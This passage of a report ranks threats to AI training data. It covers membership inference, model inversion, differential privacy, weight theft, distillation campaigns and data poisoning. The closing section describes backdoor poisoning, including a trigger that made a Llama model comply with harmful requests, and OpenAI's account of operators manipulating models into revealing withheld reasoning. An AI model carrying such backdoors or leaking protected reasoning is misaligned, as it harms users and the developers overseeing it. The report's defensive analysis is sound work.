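A positive result still raises the probability that the attacker's guess is right tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. How much the result proves depends on how likely the attacker thought the guess was beforehand. If the insurer already thinks there is a 50% chance that the applicant attends the HIV clinic, a positive result from the same attack raises this to 91%.

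In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier tests set the attack's threshold using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. When they set it using only comparison models, on an image classifier trained with standard precautions against overfitting, the false-positive rate averaged 0.033% instead of the intended 0.001%. With 1 candidate in 100 a member, an average of 67% of flagged images were members, but this varied widely between models. The attack also flagged different images when they repeated the whole experiment, so an organisation can't run it once and assume it has found all its vulnerable records.

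### Models trained on web text

The best-known early test on language models is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of open research models with up to 12 billion weights. They scored each attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and almost every result was below 0.6. The attacks did better only on computer code, scoring up to about 0.7.

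Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the attacks' weak results. A model is usually trained on each web document only about once, among billions of others, so any one document leaves little trace. Documents in the training data (members) also share a lot of text with documents outside it (non-members). On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in unseen medical papers also appeared somewhere in the training data. Some earlier attacks had looked more successful because researchers took the non-members from a later period, so the attacks could succeed by detecting newer topics. Changing a few words in a member also made the attacks classify it as a non-member.

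None of the five attacks trained comparison models, so they may have failed because they were too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and running the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 comparison models for each target. For models trained once on the usual amount of text for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but not by much.

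The attack worked better after more passes through the training data. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A larger model was also easier to attack when the amount of training text stayed the same. These models are small by commercial standards, so the results don't show how exposed the largest models are, though an attacker could hardly afford to train 128 copies of a model that large.

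Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 examples that the attack scored as most likely to be members, and 713 of them were. Half of the candidates in this experiment were members. If only 1 in 1,000 had been, only about 0.25% of the examples above the same threshold would have been members. None of the 713 could realistically be extracted, since even the most exposed would have taken more than 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. A hospital that tests only for extraction could therefore miss records whose membership an attacker can infer.

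*CheckMIABench* (2026) again found that attacks had little success in identifying training data. It takes a version of Pythia saved partway through training and compares text already used to train the model with text used later in training. Both come from the same collection, so an attack can't succeed just by detecting newer topics. As a check, the benchmark also ran classifiers on the text alone, and one that used word meanings scored 0.490 at separating the two groups, no better than chance. The most striking attack result, on a model with only 70 million weights, was about 2.5 times better than guessing at a 1% false-positive rate, and this advantage shrank on larger models.

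### Models fine-tuned on small datasets

A hospital's fine-tuned model is an easier target, because it may have been trained several times on the same few thousand letters. An attacker may also be able to download the original model and see what fine-tuning changed.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original and requires no training by the attacker. It examines only the places where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong, because both models usually give the correct token a high probability elsewhere, which reveals little. Even when the top guess is wrong, fine-tuning may have made the correct token more probable if the text was in the training data. The attack divides the sum of the increases in the correct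 tokens' log-probabilities by the sum of the decreases, and a high result suggests membership.

In tests on news articles, the attack was far less successful against models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) than against fully fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The attack may have been less successful partly because the LoRA models learned less from the articles.

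Results on medical data vary. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. They tried to tell 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data apart from 10,000 others, and did only slightly better than guessing. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports much more success against a Llama 3.2 3B Instruct model fine-tuned on healthcare text.

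The last two columns of the table apply the formula to show the chance that a flagged record is a member.

| Model and method | Training text | True positives at 1% false positives | If 1 candidate in 1,000 is a member | If 1 in 10 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemr | Questions about hospital records | 1.46% | 0.15% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Healthcare text | 17.2% | 1.7% | 66% |
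| GPT-2, LoRA | News | 1.5% | 0.15% | 14% |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | News | 82.6% | 7.6% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | News | 17.6% | 1.7% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning | News | 99.0% | 9.0% | 92% |

Llemr's low figure may be due more to the attack than to the model. Nemecek and colleagues used the simple loss test. On the healthcare text, the same test found only 4.2% of members, while the best attack found 17.2%. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) also found strong signs of membership in two small models fine-tuned on clinical notes. Nemecek and colleagues found that rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker may not need the exact text.

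These attacks use the probabilities the model gives to each token, so they are harder to carry out against an assistant that returns only its finished text. Ordinary good training practice also helps. In the image tests by Jebreel and colleagues, measures against overfitting cut the true-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut it to 0.5% and also improved accuracy.

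### Model inversion and hidden attributes

Unlike membership inference, model inversion doesn't need a record to start from. The classic example is an attack on a face-recognition system that gives each employee's name a score. The attacker submits a blank or random image, checks its score for one name, and changes the pixels to raise that score. After many rounds, the image should resemble the face the model associates with that name.

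An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel, as *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) explains. Without the weights, the attacker can use only the model's outputs. Newer attacks add an image generator trained on public photographs, which makes the results much more realistic. But a sharp picture may not be accurate, because the generator can fill in convincing details that were never in the private data.

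Carlini and colleagues distinguish model inversion from extraction because inversion recovers only the general features of a class, so it does most harm when a class contains only one person. An image recovered for the class "employee 4072" shows that employee, whereas one recovered for the class "HIV clinic" is a composite of many patients and may expose none of them. Other writers use the term more broadly, and *SoK* (2025) treats it as another name for data reconstruction. Two surveys that rank "model inversion" may therefore be ranking different attacks.

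For a hospital, the greater worry is probably attribute inference, which means using a model to learn a hidden fact about a known person, such as a diagnosis. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested this on a nine-billion-weight model they had further trained on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients. They gave the model some details about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note disclosed a sensitive diagnosis.

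The model did no better than chance when it had only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and marital status. The AUC for telling patients with a diagnosis from those without it rose to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV when the model had the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, all of which might appear in an appointment reminder. The two groups were alike in age, sex and number of notes, so those details can't explain the difference.

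Some of this was extraction, since nearly 96% of the generated notes repeated a passage from the patient's real notes. But 36% of the repeated text was template wording, and a generated note could also reveal a diagnosis by mentioning a medication or paraphrasing the patient's history. Ronaghi and colleagues chose conditions that favoured leakage by leaving names in the notes and training only on patients who had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses. They also tested a model that simply continues a note, whereas the hospital's assistant might refuse to do so.

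### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits membership inference by making a model trained with a record hard to distinguish from one trained without it. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which are identical except that one has a record the other lacks. Let M be the training method, including its random choices, and S any set of models it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

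P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This version adds a tiny allowance, δ, to the basic form's limit, under which one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

This translates directly into a limit on attackers. If S is the set of models that would lead the insurer to flag the letter, the two probabilities are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates:

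TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.74% of members, whatever method the attacker uses and even with access to the weights. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee does not rule out an attack that finds every member at the same false-positive rate, though real attacks may find far fewer.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by clipping gradients and adding random noise. At each training step, the software clips the change that each example would make to the weights, sums the clipped changes, adds the noise and updates the weights. Clipping limits any one example's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the software also tracks the total privacy loss, ε.

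Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, from scratch. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 passages, so that the added noise would be small compared with what the model learned from them together. Google tested about a million training passages for memorisation and detected none.

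However, the guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. The factor of 7.4 rises to about 55 for two copies and to more than a million for seven. An ε of 2 per letter would therefore guarantee almost no protection for the hospital's dialysis patient with 120 letters. To protect each patient, the hospital would have to define neighbouring datasets as differing by all of one patient's letters, which requires more noise for the same ε.

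Differential privacy also made VaultGemma much less accurate. It scored 11.2% on the general knowledge test TriviaQA and 51.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8% and 71.3%. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

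Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training can also make models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned a six-billion-weight model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same subjects. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 seems to have taught it almost nothing about these topics. On science topics, private training lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points.

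Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a training method that hides each record's influence keeps the model from learning a fact found in only one record. The hospital's assistant could still learn how doctors usually describe pneumonia, but it might invent the details of a rare disease that appears in two letters. Differential privacy also doesn't hide patterns shared by many records, so model inversion could still produce a typical patient of the HIV clinic.

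### How high these attacks should rank

Membership inference and inversion should rank low among threats to models trained on web-scale data. These attacks work poorly when a model is trained on each document about once, and a positive result often shows only that the training data included a public web page. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners seemed more concerned about conventional security threats than about attacks on machine learning, which is a reasonable priority for these models.

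Small models trained on records deserve more concern, but how much depends on who can use them. A model trained on one clinic's letters could expose diagnoses if it gave outsiders token probabilities, so its owner should rank membership inference near the top. For an assistant that only hospital staff can use, membership inference matters less, since many of them can already look up who has been a patient. Attribute inference should rank higher in that case, because a billing clerk may have access to the assistant and a patient's appointment details but no right to read the notes.

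The hospital can test for both before putting the assistant into use. It knows which letters it trained on and has the model's weights, so it can run stronger attacks than an outsider and measure the false positives directly. If the attacks succeed, it can remove names, make fewer passes through the letters or switch to LoRA, then test again before resorting to differential privacy, which reduces accuracy.

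## The case for ranking model theft first

Leading AI developers and US security agencies worry more about losing an entire model than about membership inference, which reveals one fact about one person, or extraction, which usually recovers one passage at a time. A finished model is the product of its developer's spending on data, computing and research, so a rival who takes or copies it gains much of the value of all three. The loss is also permanent, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

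*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, sets out the argument in detail. Building a leading model from scratch requires data, computing power and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer can memorise it.

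RAND says it chose to study weights rather than training data because developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. That supports ranking the weights above a collection of web pages, but it gives little reason to rank them above a hospital's letters or expert-written training tasks, which nobody else is supposed to have.

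Part of the agencies' concern has little to do with data. A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and might use it to plan cyberattacks. This risk may justify ranking model theft first among threats to national security, but it shouldn't raise model theft's rank among threats to training data.

Reviews often put two quite different threats under the heading of model theft:

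| | Stealing the weights | Copying through queries |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | The model itself | A different model that imitates some of its abilities |
| What the rival needs | Access to the weight file | One or more customer accounts |
| Cost afterwards | Running the model | Training a model on the answers |
| What the owner might notice | A large transfer of data, or odd use of a password | Unusual patterns among apparently ordinary customers |
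| Usual complaint | Theft or unauthorised access | Breach of the terms of use |

### Stealing the weight file

An intruder can get to a model's weight file in the same ways as a store of letters, such as by stealing a password or bribing an employee. RAND identified 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the study, *Picking AI's Brain*. The first two groups are running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

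RAND then asked experts which routes different attackers could use. These attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study defines five security levels to match. A developer at the first level should be able to stop amateurs, and one at the third should withstand organised criminals and most insiders. The fifth level is meant to resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

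The study rests mainly on interviews with 32 experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND included a route if it found evidence of real use against any digital system, but it also accepted some that experts only thought likely. The study's scores are therefore informed opinions about what attackers could do and don't measure how often models are stolen.

Large models are slower to steal because their files are so big. RAND assumed that a leading model takes up terabytes. Sending one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, or about three months if the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second. Most people who use a model at work also don't need to read the whole file, so the developer can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

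The hospital's file has much less protection of this kind. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Someone could send it over the same 100-megabit connection in about 21 minutes, or carry it out on a memory stick.

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In March 2023, Meta's Llama appeared on file-sharing networks soon after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. In both cases, the developer had let other people hold a copy, and neither leak seems to have begun with a break-in.

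More recent incidents also look like ordinary security failures. In October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI reached datasets and incomplete models belonging to a limited number of customers. An insider may not take weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors indicted in 2024 over files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software.

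Few cases of weight theft are public, so the best argument for ranking it first is its severity. This doesn't conflict much with the security leaders' case for ranking break-ins and everyday leaks first. Both would justify many of the same controls, but they differ over which stolen file would do more damage.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, complicates the argument that weights are the asset that most needs protecting. It examines research know-how, such as a more efficient way to train a model. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give it away in a conversation. The study lists 44 ways it can leak. Experts rated risks from personnel and poor procedures as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

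According to the same study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years, matching a stolen model would take an eighth of the computing power originally used to train it. The leak would still be permanent, but the model's commercial advantage would shrink as other developers caught up. Know-how could keep its value longer if it also helped a rival build the next model.

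### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can sometimes work out a small model's weights exactly, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016. Suppose the hospital sells access to a model that predicts whether a patient will be back within a month, based on ten numbers such as age and length of stay. A common kind of model, logistic regression, multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. Reversing the last step gives:

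log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b

The customer chooses the x values and the service returns p, which leaves eleven unknowns. Entering zero for every x gives b. Entering 1 for a single x and zero for the rest gives that x's weight plus b. If the service accepts these inputs and reports p precisely enough, eleven queries recover the entire model.

This doesn't work on a language model, which has billions of weights in many layers. But in 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers, so an attacker who collects enough sets of scores can work out the list's length, which was 1,024 for the smaller model. The attacker can also recover the layer's weights, apart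 from a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the scores.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because a rival doesn't need the original weights to imitate a model. Distillation trains a different set of weights to produce similar answers. Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. A typical project has five steps:

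1. The student's developer chooses an ability, such as fixing faulty code, and collects thousands of tasks that require it.
2. The developer sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. Software removes bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining tasks and answers.
5. The developer tests the student, then collects more tasks of the kinds it still gets wrong.

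In the fourth step, training reduces the student's loss on the teacher's answer. If the answer has n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the loss is:

L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

Each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token, given the task and the earlier part of the answer.

A developer distilling its own model has an advantage over an outsider because it can see the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token. After "The patient went", the teacher might give "home" 70% and "back" 20%. The student can learn from this that both words are reasonable, whereas an outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose. The outsider can make up for this by collecting more answers, or answers that include the reasoning. A worked solution to a hard problem gives the student many steps to learn from, while the final answer may be a single number.

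DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, measured how much another model could gain by learning from the answers of its own model, R1. Its 2025 paper on R1 reports that an openly available model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems after training on R1's answers, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. R1 itself solved 79.8%. The model trained on R1's answers came close to R1 on this test, but one mathematics test doesn't measure how much of R1's general ability it acquired.

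### What ten million answers cost

Suppose a rival collects 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000. They would cost $20,000 from a model priced at $2 per million tokens and $250,000 from one priced at $25.

Long answers can cost far more. At $10 per million tokens, 10 million answers, each with 20,000 tokens of code and reasoning, would cost $2 million, which is still under 3% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

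But the comparison exaggerates the saving. The rival also pays for the tasks it sends, the staff who check the answers, and a student model already good enough to learn from those answers. Distillation can spare a developer much of the expense of teaching a model to solve hard problems, but it doesn't replace the earlier training on trillions of tokens that teaches the student language and general knowledge.

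### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running campaigns to copy abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

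Teaching a model a particular skill takes far less data than the trillions of tokens used in its initial training. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, so the 150,000 answers in DeepSeek's share could make a real difference if they were good. Some of DeepSeek's prompts also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Those grades could then guide reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for the better attempts. Companies such as Mercor pay doctors and lawyers to help supply this kind of judgement.

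Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

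The evidence is fairly detailed, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the company supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Evidence that companies queried Claude on a large scale doesn't by itself show how much the answers improved their models.

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to obtain "protected reasoning", the record OpenAI withholds from users of a model's work on a task. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning in readable form, without breaking into a database or defeating the encryption.

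CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That averages four prompts per user, so a limit on each account would probably not have stopped the campaign. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. The company banned accounts, fixed the flaw and tightened its controls on new accounts.

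OpenAI's attribution is weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI links a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity is connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so the burst of prompts the following week can't have helped train it.

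Google has reported a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* points out the irony of these companies complaining about data theft. That criticism is fair, since Ahmed and colleagues got commercial models to reproduce long passages of copyrighted books. But an author's grievance against a developer isn't evidence of how much a rival gained by copying that developer's model.

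### The September 2026 advisory

The US government made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies allege that six named companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

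| Company | Period alleged | Some of the models named | What the agencies say it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Fable 5 | Training data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet | Better software engineering, customer service and image creation |
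| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Better reasoning and software engineering in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | Better coding and agents in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | Billions of tokens of output |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used unofficial middlemen, called "transfer stations", to get around the ban on customers in China. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. To save money, the companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

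The agencies go further than Anthropic and describe distillation as the core of how these companies develop models. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek allegedly obtained by distillation.

Some of the details about DeepSeek can't be right as written. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 came out. The list of its sources also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The wrong dates don't disprove the whole accusation, but they make the list an unreliable guide to which model learned from which.

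The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that allows reuse. A count of every model Moonshot learned from would therefore include both permitted and forbidden copying.

### How China and the companies replied

China's government has rejected the accusations in general terms. In July, after US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims unsupported and a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and it cited the short gap between US and Chinese releases as evidence against copying. A short gap is weak evidence, because Anthropic says MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new model within a day.

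The ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September by calling distillation a neutral and common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, as Chan reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Neither reply addresses the claims about particular companies. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, adds that none of the companies was publicly known to have rebutted the claims by 10 September. Their silence isn't an admission, but it leaves readers with only broad denials to weigh against detailed allegations.

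### Defences against distillation

The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious accounts and prompts, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. If a company suspects distillation, they recommend that it subtly alter its responses to make them less useful for training. They also recommend that companies share information, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them.

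Distillation is difficult to detect because a single request can look like any other. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

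Mistaking innocent customers for distillers could harm them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large businesses can produce some of the same signals as distillers. A hospital that used a commercial model to summarise 50,000 similar letters might look like one. If the provider responded by making its answers subtly worse, the hospital could get wrong summaries without warning. Blocking the account would at least make the problem obvious. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies test answers for such countermeasures, so the hospital might be less likely than a distiller to notice the change.

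### Whether copying a model takes its training data

Distillation is a standard technique, which is one objection to treating it as theft. The accusers, including Anthropic, agree that it can be legitimate, so the dispute is about permission. Distilling an open model under a licence that allows it is not comparable to opening thousands of false accounts to evade a ban. China would have a stronger claim of a double standard if it showed that US companies had broken the terms of Chinese models, and not merely used models that Chinese developers had made available.

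Distillation through bought answers doesn't involve a break-in, since the customer receives only what the service is designed to provide. US trade secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, but it does treat misrepresentation as improper, so using false accounts could weaken that defence. A security survey should still keep distillation separate from intrusion, since stronger passwords on the weight store wouldn't prevent distillation.

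The most important objection here is that a copied model need not reveal the original dataset. Suppose a developer pays lawyers to write 20,000 tasks about flaws in commercial leases, then trains a model on them. A rival with its own leases asks the model about them and trains a student model on the answers. The rival may never see any of the 20,000 tasks, and an investigator who compared the two datasets might find no matching text.

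The developer's proprietary data has still lost value, even though nobody took the data itself. The tasks were valuable because they gave the developer's model a skill that competing models lacked, and now a competitor's model has much of that skill. The objection is much stronger for sensitive data. When another model learns to write good discharge letters, this reveals nothing about a person whose medical history was in the training set, unless the teacher's answers included that person's details.

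Stealing a model's weights endangers sensitive data more than distillation does, because the thief can query the model without request limits, filters or logs. How much training data the thief could recover depends on how much of it the weights encode.

### Why most firms have little to lose

Most organisations rent their models from a supplier. If a rival copies the supplier's model, the supplier loses revenue, while its customers may get a cheaper alternative. Firms that rent their models would therefore have had good reason to leave model theft out of their top three risks in the Cloud Security Alliance's finance survey.

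Some renters do have a model to protect. A firm that pays a supplier to fine-tune a model on its private data may own a set of added weights, stored on the supplier's computers. A firm can also build a specialised assistant on a rented model, and a competitor could train its own model on the assistant's answers. The harm would depend on whether those answers contain anything the competitor couldn't get from the supplier's model directly.

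A developer whose models are better than any public model should probably rank theft of the weights first, even if it has never suffered one, because a single theft could cost a great deal and nobody could undo it. Copying a model through queries should rank lower per incident, since the rival gets only an imitation of selected abilities and has to pay to train it. But this copying appears to happen far more often, so the total loss could still be large.

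Model theft matters less to the hospital as a commercial threat. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that its developer has already made public, and the hospital's base model may well be one. Only the hospital has the changes made by fine-tuning, and it should guard the file that contains them mainly to protect the patients whose letters were used to make them.

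## The case for ranking tampering with training data first

Stealing the hospital's training data doesn't affect how well its assistant works, but altering the letters the assistant learns from may make it unsafe without anyone knowing. Machine-learning teams ranked this kind of tampering, called poisoning, first in the 2020 interviews, though OWASP's latest Top 10 ranks it fifth.

The argument for putting integrity before secrecy is that poisoned data can do damage far beyond the data's owner. A leaked letter harms the patient it describes and the hospital that lost it. Invented letters that pair a common drug with a dangerous dose could affect every later patient who takes the drug, including those who first visit the hospital after the model is trained. Poisoning may also go unnoticed for longer than theft. Thieves often reveal a theft by selling or publishing what they took, but a poisoner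 has no reason to reveal the attack, and a doctor who spots one wrong dose will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

### Poisoning and backdoors

General poisoning changes a model's behaviour for everyone. If the assistant gives the wrong dose whenever the drug comes up, a pharmacist who tests it has a fair chance of noticing.

A backdoor is harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters or a particular phrase. To create one, the attacker adds training examples in which the bad behaviour follows the trigger. Training then makes that behaviour more likely after the trigger and changes little else. The pharmacist could test hundreds of prescriptions without finding the problem, unless one of them included the trigger.

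### Where tampering can enter

The open web is the easiest place to tamper with training data, because anyone can publish there. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two methods. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys web domains that a dataset points to and replaces their content. This can cost about $1,000, or as little as $60 for one image dataset. Frontrunning poisoning targets sites such as Wikipedia that publish copies of their pages at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the dataset before volunteers undo it.

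Bought datasets and downloaded models can contain poison that their suppliers failed to catch. Labellers can add more, since their job is to change the data. The contractor who marks diagnoses in the hospital's letters could mark some of them wrongly on purpose. A company that fine-tunes its chatbot on users' conversations has even less control, because any user can add to the training data.

### The 250-document experiment

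In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

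The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Reaching 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Gibberish is harmless, and users would notice it at once. The team chose it partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

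The team did test a more dangerous behaviour in fine-tuning, by teaching Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues suggest that someone could infiltrate the contractors who supply it, but add that there has been less research on how feasible this is. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies only to one harmless behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights.

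### What later experiments found

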